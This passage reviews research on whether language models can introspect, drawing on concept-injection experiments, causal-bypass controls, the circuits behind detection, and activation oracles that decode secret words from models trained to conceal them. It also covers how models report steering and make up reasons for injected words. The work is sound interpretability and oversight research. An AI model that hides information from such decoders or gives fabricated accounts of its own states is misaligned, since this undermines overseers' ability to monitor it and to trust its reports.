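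A model can therefore write "no" even when the injection has a detectable effect, much as the effect in Belkhir and colleagues' patients showed up in slow answers that were still correct. Nobody has established why the signal fades. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training may have discouraged models from claiming unusual abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reuses Lindsey's prompt and grading rule with another model, and traces detection to a circuit in which evidence of an injection switches off a default "no".

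### Is the content available?

To test identification, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts and an option for no injection, then asked for the number of the injected concept. They shuffled the list between trials so that a bias toward saying "death" would not favour any one number. With the most successful prompt, the correct option scored 99.9% for programming, 89% for death and 86% for truth. The model never identified cats or bread.

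They summarise such results as mutual information, which measures in bits how much the chosen number reveals about the injected concept. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits, which is like narrowing nine possibilities down to about three:

9 ÷ 2^1.66 ≈ 2.8

This may still be compatible with a content-agnostic mechanism, because the two groups set different tasks. Lederman and Mahowald asked the model to produce one word out of its whole vocabulary, while Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offered a short list and read the result at layer 62, before the signal weakened. People can also often pick the right name from a list when they cannot recall it unaided.

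Lindsey had also found that content can survive after an injection ends. He asked the model which word it thought about while reading the sentence that followed, and injected an unrelated word only during that sentence. A grader matched the answer to one of ten words, so chance was 10%. All the Claude models both named a related word and repeated the sentence correctly at rates well above chance. But the question assumed that the model was thinking about a word, so the model did not have to detect anything unusual.

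Lederman and Mahowald reply that these effects may persist without the network recognising them as the result of an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, and their own data give a reason for caution. With the prompt that produced 1.66 bits, the model's choice of number depended on the concept even though its "yes" or "no" answers detected injections no better than chance.

The paper's best evidence for a link between detection and identification is that prompts that improved one tended to improve the other, with a correlation of 0.68 across the 24 prompts. In the two larger models, the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.19, and neither was statistically significant. A correlation across prompts could also arise because some prompts make the model more willing to answer both questions.

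Together, the experiments support a narrower claim than either paper's title suggests. Information about the injected concept can remain in the network and influence a later choice, but there is little evidence that detection depends on it. Researchers could test this more directly by making the same injection in two separate copies of a trial, removing the steering, and then asking one copy whether a concept was injected and the other which concept it was. If detection depends on this information, the model should identify the same injections it detects, even among trials with the same prompt, concept and strength.

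Lindsey's random vectors were much less noticeable to the network than concept vectors of the same length, which complicates the content-agnostic account. If the network detected any unusual activity, it should notice both equally. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that random noise of matching length barely changed the probability of "yes". The network seems to detect mainly certain directions, perhaps those that later layers normally use, but it could do so without recording which direction was active.

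### Newer models and wider replications

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) describes a new injection test on Claude. The researchers first found, for every word in the vocabulary, the pattern of activity that makes Claude more likely to say that word later. When they injected the pattern for "lightning" while Claude was still reading the question, Claude reported a thought about lightning. They say the same happened with many other concepts.

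They also asked Claude to think of a sport silently. The pattern for "soccer" was active just before it answered. When they replaced this with the pattern for "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. Claude's report therefore depended on the content of the pattern, which meets Lindsey's grounding criterion.

These results are strong evidence that some internal content can reach Claude's reports, but weaker evidence that Claude can detect an injection. The researchers chose the patterns because they could make Claude say particular words, so it is not surprising that Claude said them. Anthropic's article, a summary of the longer paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives an example of the injection test but no success or false positive rate to compare with the 20% for Opus 4.1.

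Results on open-weight models are mixed. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reproduced Lindsey's pattern of detection in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, but both models also reported an injection when only the prompt had pushed a concept. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. Yet Pearson-Vogel and colleagues obtained a balanced accuracy of 79% to 94% from the same model when they added any of their documents to the prompt, and 55% when they added none.

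Shiller (2026) repeated a year's worth of these experiments on a wide range of models in *LLM Introspection*. He calls the findings "fairly messy" and thinks other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. He does not rule out introspection in the most capable models, but researchers outside the companies that own them cannot run injections on them. He thinks it is now up to researchers with access to show that those models are different.

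## Is the model's report about the injected state, or only another effect of it?

A vector added to a model's residual stream passes through the same layers that produce the answer, so it can change what the model says about its own state even if nothing in the network has detected that state. For example, when steering makes a model say that it is thinking about "love", the same vector might have made it answer "love" if the question had been about its favourite word.

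A little arithmetic shows how direct this route can be. In its final step, a language model scores each possible next word by comparing the residual stream with a fixed vector u for that word. If we leave aside rescaling and anything the later layers do in response, adding αv to an activation h changes the score like this:

score = u · (h + αv) = u · h + α(u · v)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two vectors and adding the results. If u · v is 0.5 for the word "love" and α is 4, the score for "love" rises by 2 points, which makes the word about seven times as likely relative to any word the vector doesn't affect. This increase can happen without the network recognising anything about its own state.

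### How a patient's speech differs

A patient's report also comes from the brain that the surgeon is stimulating, so this difficulty isn't unique to models. But when Penfield stimulated the hand area, the patient described the tingling using language areas that were mostly several centimetres away. If the current disrupted a language area, the patient often fell silent or used the wrong word, which Penfield could notice. A transformer has no such separation, because every layer adds to one running sum and the final step turns that sum into words. The researcher can partly separate the injection from the answer only by injecting early or by stopping the injection before the model begins to write.

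Observers can also see a patient's hand twitch or record from her muscles, so they don't have to rely on what she says. A model's only behaviour in these experiments is its text. Researchers can record the activations, but finding the injected vector there shows only that the injection worked. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, list the lack of a body among the key differences between Claude and a human mind.

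The model also learned to talk about inner life from people's written descriptions of their own. Lindsey warns that this gives models "a playbook for *acting* like introspective agents", whether or not they introspect. A patient learned her vocabulary from other people too, but she learned to apply it to her own sensations. A model could learn that people in brain experiments tend to report strange experiences, and then write similar reports.

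### Causal bypassing

To show that a report depends on an internal state, an experimenter changes the state and checks whether the report changes too. But the intervention may change the report by a route that doesn't pass through the state. Morris and Plunkett (2025) named this problem "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*.

Suppose researchers train a model to take risks, and it then describes itself as a risk-taker. The model may have some access to how it now makes decisions, or the training may have separately taught it to choose gambles and to call itself a risk-taker. Morris and Plunkett compare the second possibility to a person who correctly says she uses a certain mental shortcut, but only because she has read that people generally do.

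They argue that an experiment can rule out bypassing only if the intervention could not plausibly produce a correct report except through the state. Naming an injected concept fails this test because steering can make the model say the word directly, whereas detecting that a concept had been injected seemed to pass.

In a comment on their post, Derek Shiller, who later repeated many of these experiments, described how detection might fail as well. A vector for "ocean" might make a model more likely to mention the ocean soon, and claiming to detect an injected thought would give it a chance to do so. Similarly, a playwright who will win a thousand dollars for working the word "aardvark" naturally into a play about Penfield could have the patient say yes when Penfield asks during the operation whether she feels anything, because she can then describe an aardvark. The playwright needn't have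 any view about what she feels. Morris and Plunkett then added a note to their post accepting that detection might not avoid the problem either.

Lindsey tested this idea with a new prompt that asked the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 could now mention the injected concept whichever answer it gave, but it still succeeded on 18% of trials, close to the original 20%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a stricter version that offered a reward for detection and a penalty for mentioning any concept. The two open-weight models tested still detected injections at moderate rates and produced no false positives. A tendency to mention the concept therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason models report an injection.

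### Does an injection make the model agree to anything?

A cruder form of bypassing would be a general bias towards "yes". Lindsey's unrelated questions showed no sign of one in Opus 4.1.

Lederman and Mahowald asked their two open-weight models 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no", with 15,000 injection trials for each model. Among the questions that each model normally answered "no", the answers to only one changed much. Qwen answered that it had a special interest in fruits 22.7% of the time, which may be related to its tendency to guess "apple". Llama answered that snakes have eyelids 11.2% of the time.

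These questions are quite unlike the one about injected thoughts, so Lederman and Mahowald also wrote some that resembled it. They told Qwen that they could give it the sensation of having hands and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it had hands it could feel. When they injected at layer 30 with the highest strength, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time. They used the same format to ask whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, and Qwen answered yes in 16.3% of its coherent answers at the same setting. Without an injection, it always answered the cow question correctly.

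Qwen's detection rate for real injections at that layer was 53.9%, averaged over all strengths. A bias as large as the one for hands could therefore account for only about half of its reports.

Lederman and Mahowald compared Qwen's reports about itself with its reports about another model, using a transcript of a researcher questioning that model about injected thoughts. Qwen said yes at similar rates in both cases at many layers, but at others it said yes much more often about itself. They first took this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state, but later lost confidence in that reading. When they put the question about Qwen itself into an equally long transcript, its detection rate in the early layers fell to about the level for the other model, so much of the gap had come from the length of the prompt. With a short prompt about another model, the gap often remained but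 was smaller.

Injections seem to influence the model's answers most when it is unsure of them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that an injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on plain factual questions, by up to 8 points on matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and by up to 25.8 points on factual questions that the model often gets wrong. The largest change on the question about injection was 39.1 points, but with several of their prompts, the probability changed more on the questions the model often gets wrong.

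### Looking at scores instead of answers

Counting "yes" answers can hide a bias when the model starts out very sure of "no". Here is an invented example in which an injection reduces the lead of "no" by 4 points on two questions:

| Question | Lead of "no" before | Probability of "yes" before | Lead of "no" after | Probability of "yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | 10 | 0.005% | 6 | 0.2% |
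| Do you detect an injected thought? | 4 | 1.8% | 0 | 50% |

The injection has affected both questions equally, but counting answers would show a large effect on one and none on the other.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) measured how much injection raised the score for "yes" relative to "no", both on the detection question and on factual questions whose answer is "no". It tested Llama-3.1-8B, which is far smaller than the models Lindsey used, at 40 combinations of layer and strength. The increases on the two kinds of question were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of −0.006 points, so a general bias toward "yes" explained all of the model's apparent detection.

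*Introspection or Entropy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends this comparison to 14 open-weight models. On average, the detection question moved only 0.013 points more than the factual ones, but results for individual models ranged from 4.14 points more in a small Qwen model to 2.83 points less in a larger one.

The post attributes much of the movement to a loss of certainty. On this account, an injection shrinks the lead of whichever answer the model favors, so it would make the model less sure that the Earth isn't flat and also less sure that it is round. Reversing the questions gave mixed results for individual models. But sorting all the questions by how sure the model had been at the start showed that large leads for "yes" and for "no" both tended to shrink.

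A loss of certainty can't be the whole explanation. If an injection only erased the lead of "no", the probability of "yes" could rise no higher than 50%. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' main model, it approached 100% a few layers before the end. Lederman and Mahowald also looked inside their two large models during the plain factual questions. At most layers, the injection either left the likelihood of "yes" relative to "no" unchanged or reduced it. The bias seems able to explain apparent detection in some small models but not all of it in larger ones.

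Hahami and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with tasks that a bias towards "yes" cannot affect. In one, they injected a concept while the model read one of five sentences, then asked it which sentence had the injected thought. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose correctly about 88% of the time at the best combination of layer and strength, compared with 20% for guessing. In a version with ten sentences, its accuracy averaged 16.8% over all the combinations, compared with 10% for guessing.

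So the same family of models can fail the yes-or-no test and pass this one. But passing doesn't require the network to recognise a thought as injected. An injection might just make one sentence stand out, so that later layers draw more on it and on the number beside it.

Random vectors are another common control, and Opus 4.1 detected them far less often than concept vectors of the same length. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that vectors of the same length can still disrupt the computation by different amounts. If later layers make more use of directions that represent concepts, a concept vector may disrupt the computation more than a random one does, and a model could report it more often for that reason alone.

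### Stopping the injection before the answer

The simplest way to stop an injected vector from directly producing the answer is to remove it before the model writes anything. Lederman and Mahowald did this with Qwen, injecting the concept while the model read the prompt and stopping at the end of the user's message. They compared these trials with their earlier ones, in which the injection had continued throughout the answer.

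Detection hardly changed. The difference was not significant at four of the layers, and at most of the others the rate was only slightly lower. But mentions of the concept fell sharply for injections at layers 50 to 90. So for these later layers, the model could say that something had happened without continued injection, but often needed it to produce the right word.

Mentions of the concept did not fall significantly for injections at layers 20 to 40, possibly because an early injection alters the prompt's stored vectors in more layers than a late one does. More of the injected content may therefore remain when the model begins to answer.

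Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also remove the injected vector before asking their question. They cited this design in a reply to *Introspection or Entropy*, whose experiments kept the steering on, and pointed out that their model could still pick the concept from a list, which a bias towards "yes" would not help it do. This answers the charge of bias well, but not Lederman and Mahowald's objection that a trace can persist without the network recognising it as an injection. Removing the injected vector early prevents it from affecting the answer directly, but it could still do so indirectly through the stored vectors.

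*Introspection or Entropy* also tests whether detection depends on content. The prompt asked about one concept, and the injected vector represented either that concept or a very different one. A model that could identify the injected concept should be more likely to answer yes when the two matched, but none of the 14 models showed a significant difference. The results were averaged over many layers and injection strengths, which might hide an effect that occurs at only a few of them. Still, the result fits Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection carries little information about the concept.

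In the experiment where Claude reported a thought about lightning, Anthropic's researchers wrote the start of Claude's answer, a claim to have detected something, so they were testing only whether it would name the right concept. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the injected pattern didn't make Claude say "lightning" until the point in the answer where the sentence called for the content of the thought.

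The researchers then split each ordinary concept vector into two parts. One part was a combination of the patterns that make Claude more likely to say particular words later, and it carried only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. Injecting this part alone produced correct names nearly as often as injecting the pure word pattern. Injecting the rest produced few correct names, even at several times the strength. When they also held the relevant word patterns at their normal values, the effect of this larger part almost disappeared.

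This is strong evidence about how a concept gets into Claude's report, and it counts against the simplest version of the "love" example, in which the vector makes Claude say the word wherever it can. It doesn't settle whether Claude recognised a thought about lightning. The part of the vector that matters is the part that makes Claude more likely to say the word, and a question that fits the word might be enough to prompt Claude to say it.

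### The circuit behind "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. The researchers usually injected concepts at layer 37 of 62. They analysed the later MLPs in terms of features, patterns of activity that tend to respond to one kind of content, and found a two-stage circuit.

In the layers just after the injection, many features become more active as the vector gets stronger. The paper calls them evidence carriers. Some match the concept, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept is granite. Others respond to more general things, such as interjections.

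From about layer 45 onwards, a much smaller set of features promotes the answer "No". The paper calls these gates. They are most active when there is no injection, and the evidence carriers suppress them. Let e be the total evidence in an invented example:

gate = 6 − e, or 0 if the result is negative

lead of "yes" over "no" = 2 − gate

With no injection, e is 0, the gate is 6 and the lead is −4, so the model outputs "no". If an injection raises e to 5, the gate falls to 1 and the lead becomes +1, so the model outputs "yes". In this example, the vector works by removing most of the gate's suppression of "yes", not by promoting "yes" directly.

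To test the gates, the researchers left the injection in place but reset the gates to their values without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the answer began with a claim to have detected something, the rate at which the model named the right concept fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. In the opposite test, they copied the gates' values from runs with an injection into runs without one, and the model claimed to detect an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Interfering with the features that most strongly promote "Yes" had almost no effect.

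The paper also rules out the simple explanation that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that favours "yes". If that were all, reversing such a vector should favour "no". The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model was good at detecting, subtracted one vector from the other and injected the difference in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, both directions led to detection, which a single "yes" direction cannot explain but a circuit that responds to many kinds of disturbance can.

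Many of the gate features are also active in ordinary text around negative answers to questions, so they may be part of a general tendency to answer "no". If Qwen has similar gates, that could explain why an injection also led it to claim that it had hands. Even with the gates suppressed, the model's knowledge still supports "no" when someone asks whether the Earth is flat, but it may have little besides this tendency to produce a "no" when someone asks about an odd sensation. Researchers could check this by recording the gates' activity while asking about hands.

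*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) traces introspective reports to a small circuit of attention heads that recurs in three families of models. But in Gemma, no single head seemed to matter much for detection. The two circuits may serve different tasks or be parts of a larger circuit.

The same paper argues that detecting a change inside the network counts as introspective access if the report depends on the change, the influence stays inside the network and the answer isn't a direct translation of the change. The circuit in Gemma arguably meets this standard, since it turns a vector for "granite" into evidence that something is wrong, and then into an answer about injection. The circuit helps the model detect a disturbance more than it helps the model identify its own thoughts.

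### What post-training contributes

Gemma's base model reported an injection on about 40% of the trials that had one and on 42.3% of those that did not. It reported injections often, but its reports did not depend on whether the researcher had made one. This is what one would expect from a system that had learned only how people talk about their minds.

The developers of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, published copies from each stage of training, which show when the connection appears. The first stage after the base model was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The copy from that stage still reported many injections that had not happened and could not tell trials with an injection from trials without one. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred of two answers to the same prompt, false positives fell almost to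 zero, while the model still detected some real injections.

The researchers repeated this step in several ways on the fine-tuned copy and subtracted the false positive rate from the detection rate each time. Training on pairs of better and worse answers gave a difference of +14.4 percentage points. Training the model to imitate only the better answers gave −13.5, which means it reported injections more often when there were none than when there was one. The comparison between answers therefore seems to matter. The effect survived the removal of any one topic from the training data, so the subject of the answers does not seem to matter. Nobody has explained why learning to prefer some answers on unrelated subjects should help a model detect an injection.

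Learned refusal also seems to reduce reports. Gemma's detection rate was 10.8% with refusal and 63.8% without it, although the false positive rate also rose from 0% to 7.3% without it.

### Training a model to report injections

Researchers can also train models to report injected concepts. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. The best model detected 95.5% of the injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named 71.2% of the concepts correctly. None of the seven trained models reported an injection when nothing had been injected.

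The trained models did not learn to notice every kind of disturbance. Rivera and Africa made vectors for the same concepts by other methods and measured how closely they lined up with the vectors used in training, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Gemma 2 9B had learned to recognise injections made in a particular way: it detected 64% to 96% of the vectors that scored about 0.7 or more, at most 9% of those below 0.3, and none of the random ones.

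Detection didn't help the models resist steering, either. Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the wrong answer more often after training than before. Gemma's rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This was partly because the untrained models tended to produce nonsense under strong steering, whereas the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. A model can therefore learn to report steering accurately while the steering still controls what it does.

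Training may also create a bypass. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, studied reports about simple internal signals, such as the activation of a single neuron. A model trained on ordinary examples can learn to predict the neuron's value from other signals that usually accompany it, so its reports are usually right but don't depend on the neuron. Tang and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning had this effect. When they instead changed the value artificially during training and required the model to report the new value, its reports became more accurate, especially on data unlike the training examples.

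Hahami and colleagues' training on injected sentences had a narrower effect than their summary suggests. The smallest Llama model's average accuracy at identifying which of ten sentences had received the injection rose from 9.6% to 60.6%. They also report a gain on a task the model had not trained for, identifying which of two sentences received the stronger injection, but accuracy there rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

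Success after training is also weak evidence of what a model reports without it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a state that represents pain. The state changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could still decode it at the point where the model formed its answer. With training, the model learned to name the state without error. Without that training, the researchers' questions produced almost no reports beyond those in matched control trials, with one exception, an excess of 2.2 percentage points. The information was available to the layers that write the answer, but without training the model didn't use it to report the state.

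### A word put in the model's mouth

Lindsey's prefilled-word experiment tests the model without asking it to look for an injection. He showed Claude a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then wrote in a random word, such as "bread", as if it were Claude's answer, and asked whether Claude had meant to say it or had said it by accident.

Claude usually called the word an accident, much as Penfield's patients disowned the movements he caused. Lindsey then repeated the experiment, injecting the vector for "bread" while Claude was reading the sentence, before the word appeared. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often. Instead, it claimed to have meant the word and made up a reason, though in one case it backed away from that reason as too strange. Lindsey still counted answers like that one as accepting the word, which makes the effect look somewhat stronger than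 it was.

A general bias doesn't explain the result well. Claude accepted the word more often when Lindsey injected the matching concept before it than when he injected a random different concept. Injecting the matching concept after the word had appeared, while Claude read the question about it, did not have a similar effect. A vector that simply made Claude more agreeable, or more likely to talk about bread, should have worked at that later point too.

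Lindsey concludes that Claude partly relies on its earlier activations to judge whether it produced a word. If Claude had only reread the conversation and worked out what it would have said, injecting the vector should have made no difference, because the text was the same. The effect was strongest when he injected the vector slightly more than halfway through the network. The layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts, about two thirds of the way through, was not effective here, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

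Another possible reading is that the injection changed what the sentence meant to Claude, so that "bread" seemed a natural response to it. Claude would then be judging whether the word fit, not recalling an intention to say it. Lindsey checked that Claude could still copy the sentence exactly, but this doesn't rule that out, because a network can keep the exact words in some layers while representing their meaning differently in others. On either reading, Claude's answer depends on the content of an earlier internal state that isn't visible in the text.

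### What survives the controls

Nobody has run all of these tests on the same model. Lindsey ran the prefilled-word experiment on Claude, Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen about hands and cows, and the circuit with the gates comes from Gemma, so each result might not hold for the other models.

The best-supported claim is that some large models can detect that an injection has disturbed their processing. At certain layers and strengths, Qwen reported injections more often than it agreed to similar false claims, and it detected them about as well after the steering had stopped. In Gemma, researchers found a plausible mechanism and changed the model's answer by manipulating it. The claim holds for only a fraction of trials, and not for small models whose answers shift just as much on an unrelated question about the shape of the Earth.

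Correctly naming the injected concept is much weaker evidence, because the vector can make the model produce the word directly. The best evidence that content matters comes from the prefilled-word experiment, where the injected concept changed Claude's judgement about who had produced a word. But Claude made that judgement without reporting the injection, and it invented reasons for having chosen "bread".

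## When can a self-report serve as a measurement?

A self-report can serve as a measurement if researchers know how often it is wrong, both when something has happened and when nothing has, and if they measured those error rates under conditions close to those in which they will rely on the report. Patients' reports come closer to this standard than models' reports do, although the published error rates seem at first to suggest the opposite.

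### Patients and models side by side

| | Patients with implanted electrodes | Claude Opus 4.1 | Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Fox and Parvizi | Lindsey | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Question asked | Open, such as "Did you notice anything?" | Whether the model detects an injected thought, and what it is about | The same |
| Warning given | Patients knew that doctors were stimulating their brains | Injections would occur on half of the trials | The same |
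| False positives | 11 of 159 (6.9%) | 0 of 100 | 0 of 30 (Qwen) and 0 of 50 (Llama) |
| What counts as a miss | Unknown, because a site may have no effect to report | Any failure to report the injection and name the word | For detection, a coherent answer that does not report the injection |
| Outside checks | In related studies, nerve recordings and the side of the body | The injected word | The injected word, and the scores for "yes" and "no" inside the network |

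The false positive rates are not directly comparable, because the patients and the models answered different questions. A patient asked "Did you notice anything?" can mention an itch, a smell or a passing mood. The researchers described one kind of event to the models beforehand and asked whether it had occurred. When Lindsey asked Claude an open question instead, it answered yes on 20% of trials with no injection.

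Patients also had more opportunity than the model to confuse one trial with the next, since each model trial was a fresh conversation. Fox and Parvizi describe sessions of 45 to 90 minutes, typically with 10 to 20 seconds between stimulations, so a smell from a real trial could last into a sham. Cognitive impairment, which is common in severe epilepsy, does not seem to explain the patients' errors. Among the 32 patients with recorded IQ scores, IQ was not significantly related to the false positive rate.

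Misses are even harder to compare, because a researcher who adds a vector knows there was something to report, while a doctor who turns on a current knows only that it flowed. Lyu and colleagues compared sites in the cingulate cortex and precuneus that produced simple bodily sensations or movements with silent sites no more than 5 mm away in the same patients. The responsive sites had stronger connections to the rear part of the insula, which represents the body. A patient who reports nothing at a silent site may have had nothing to report, because the current's effects may not have reached the regions that produce a sensation. The 87% of sites in the front of the insula that were silent therefore can't be counted as misses.

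Even for models, the detection rate depends on which answers researchers count. Suppose 100 injections produce 60 garbled answers, 20 reports of an injection and 20 denials. The detection rate is 20% if the garbled answers count as failures and 50% if they are excluded. Lederman and Mahowald excluded garbled answers, and they kept settings where as few as 5% of answers were coherent. They also chose Llama's injection strengths partly because detection peaked at 25% or higher, which would tend to raise the average detection rate.

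### What a perfect record can show

If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials with no false positives | Highest plausible true rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

Although the models made no errors, their true error rates could be as high as about 10% for Qwen, 6% for Llama and 3% for Claude. The patients' result is compatible with a true error rate of roughly 4% to 12%. Qwen and Llama might therefore be no more accurate than the patients, even though their question was easier. A researcher would need about 3,000 trials without an error to show that a rate is below 0.1%.

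Most of the 3,000 trials should use different prompts. With no injection, runs of the same prompt differ only in the random choice of words, and a researcher can read the probability that the answer begins with "yes" from a single run. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did this and found a probability of 0.8% for one of their prompts. The rate for other wordings, conversations and tasks is much less certain.

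### How often a positive report is right

A low false positive rate may still be too high if the event is rare. Suppose that a company uses a model's reports to look for tampering with its activations, and that 1% of cases involve an injection. This 1% is an assumption, since nobody knows how often anything comparable would happen. Suppose also that the model detects 20% of injections, as Opus 4.1 did at the best layer and strength. With p for the share of cases that have an injection and d for the detection rate:

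share of positive reports that are right = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

For 10,000 cases, this gives:

| | False positive rate of 3% | False positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Injections | 100 | 100 |
| Correct positive reports | 20 | 20 |
| False positive reports | 297 | About 10 |
| Share of positive reports that are right | 6% | 67% |

Lindsey's 100 trials without an error are consistent with both columns, so the company cannot use them to determine whether one in 16 positive reports is correct or two in three.

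If half of the trials in an experiment had an injection, the same model with a 3% false positive rate would be right in 87% of its positive reports. The difference comes entirely from how common injections are. A negative report would be of little use to the company in either column. At a 3% false positive rate, about 0.8% of cases where the model reported nothing would still have an injection, compared with 1% of all cases.

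### Checks that don't rely on the model's word

Researchers can measure the scores behind a model's answer instead of relying on the written answer. On trials where Qwen and Llama denied an injection, the middle layers often favoured "yes" far more than they did without one. A researcher could therefore count a detection whenever the ratio of "yes" to "no" at a chosen layer exceeds every value from the sham trials. This would catch some injections that the model denies, but it would measure how the injection changes the scores for a question, which is not necessarily introspection. The researcher would still need control questions to rule out a bias towards "yes".

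Another check is to give the model a task it can do well only if the injection influences its choice. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept at different strengths into two sentences and asked which injection was stronger. They ran each pair twice, swapping the strengths, so that a preference for the first sentence would cancel out. Without special training, the largest Gemma model they tested chose correctly about 95% of the time at its best setting.

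The swap also makes low scores informative. A model that ignored the injection would score 50%, but the smallest Llama model averaged 30.2% before training. The injections apparently pushed its choices towards the wrong sentence. A researcher who looked only for scores above chance would have missed this effect.

Researchers can also follow the injection into later layers, as they did in Gemma when they found the features that suppress "no". Doctors can do something roughly similar by sending single pulses into a silent site and recording from electrodes elsewhere. If the later activity changes but the report does not, the intervention had an effect the subject didn't report. If nothing changes beyond the site, there was probably little to report.

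### Decoders trained to read activations

Researchers also train language models to describe the activations of other models, an approach that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues call the describing model an activation oracle (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). They usually make it by fine-tuning a copy of the target, the model they want to study.

To question an oracle, researchers run the target on some text and save its activations at one layer. They then give the oracle a prompt that contains one placeholder for each saved vector, followed by a question such as whether the text is positive. At an early layer, they add each saved vector v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder, after rescaling v to the length of h:

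h′ = h + (length of h) × v ÷ (length of v)

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. The examples were questions about instructions the target had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the saved activations.

They then tested the oracles on models trained to conceal information. In one test, 20 models each produced hints about a secret word without using the word itself. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the network's internals. The word did not appear in the target model's input text, so the oracle had to get it from the activations.

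A decoder also needs a known error rate, which its stated confidence does not supply. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles on secret words. The oracles were right on 17% to 65% of samples, and their confidence ratings, from 0 to 100, did not help to separate right answers from wrong ones. One oracle gave 100% for both a right answer and a wrong one. When the researchers asked for each answer 20 times, the right one came up in 75% of the samples and the wrong one in 10%.

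Torrielli and colleagues got better results still by having each oracle score all 20 candidate words, which raised accuracy on every oracle and more than doubled it on one. The oracles' activations therefore contained information about the right word that their free answers often left out. Confidence ratings are also self-reports, and they failed here, where researchers could check them against thousands of known answers.

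Training can also make a decoder miss specific information. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that an oracle trained on the activations of a model hiding the word "leaf" became worse at finding "leaf", although they had expected it to become especially good at this. In the clearest case, an ordinary oracle recovered the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for oracles trained on a model hiding the same word.

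Probes could still find the missing word inside the oracle, so the oracle had read the word but failed to report it. This may be because the word was present throughout the oracle's training and so never helped it answer a question. If models learn to report on themselves in a similar way, they may report sudden changes better than constant conditions, but nobody has tested this.

Natural language autoencoders can be trained without questions that have known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation similar to the original (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*).

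A good reconstruction shows that the description contains information about the activation, but not that every statement in it is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The paper calls this implausible rather than false, because the network may have been computing something about dogs. Researchers can check descriptions in the secret-word experiments because they know the word, but for most ordinary activations they have no known answer to check against.

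Decoders are also less independent of the target model than a nerve recording is of a patient's report. An activation oracle is usually a copy of the target model with extra training, and researchers give it activations by adding vectors, much as in concept injection. The model's self-report and the oracle's output may therefore match because both are wrong in the same way. A match is stronger evidence if researchers have tested the oracle on similar states whose content they know.

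### Does the model know more than an outsider?

A self-report can be correct without showing that the model has access to its internal state. A model that predicts it will answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France is probably right, but an outsider could make the same prediction. Researchers test for privileged access by comparing the model's predictions about itself with those of an outside predictor that has the same evidence. If the model's predictions are no more accurate, it may be inferring its behavior from that evidence.

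Lederman and Mahowald cite evidence both for and against introspection in models. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model could predict its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Song and colleagues (2025) found that some smaller models failed to introspect about their own knowledge of language. They also argue for a more demanding definition of introspection, in which privileged access matters.

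One comparison is not enough, because the first model may just be better at predicting. Researchers can check this by having each model predict both. Here is an invented example:

| | Predicts A's answers | Predicts B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 45% |
| Model B, trained on A's past answers | 50% | |
| Model B | | 58% |
| Model A, trained on B's past answers | | 48% |

Model A predicts itself better than model B predicts it, and B predicts itself better than A predicts B, even after training. General skill at prediction cannot explain both results, though it might have if A had predicted both models better.

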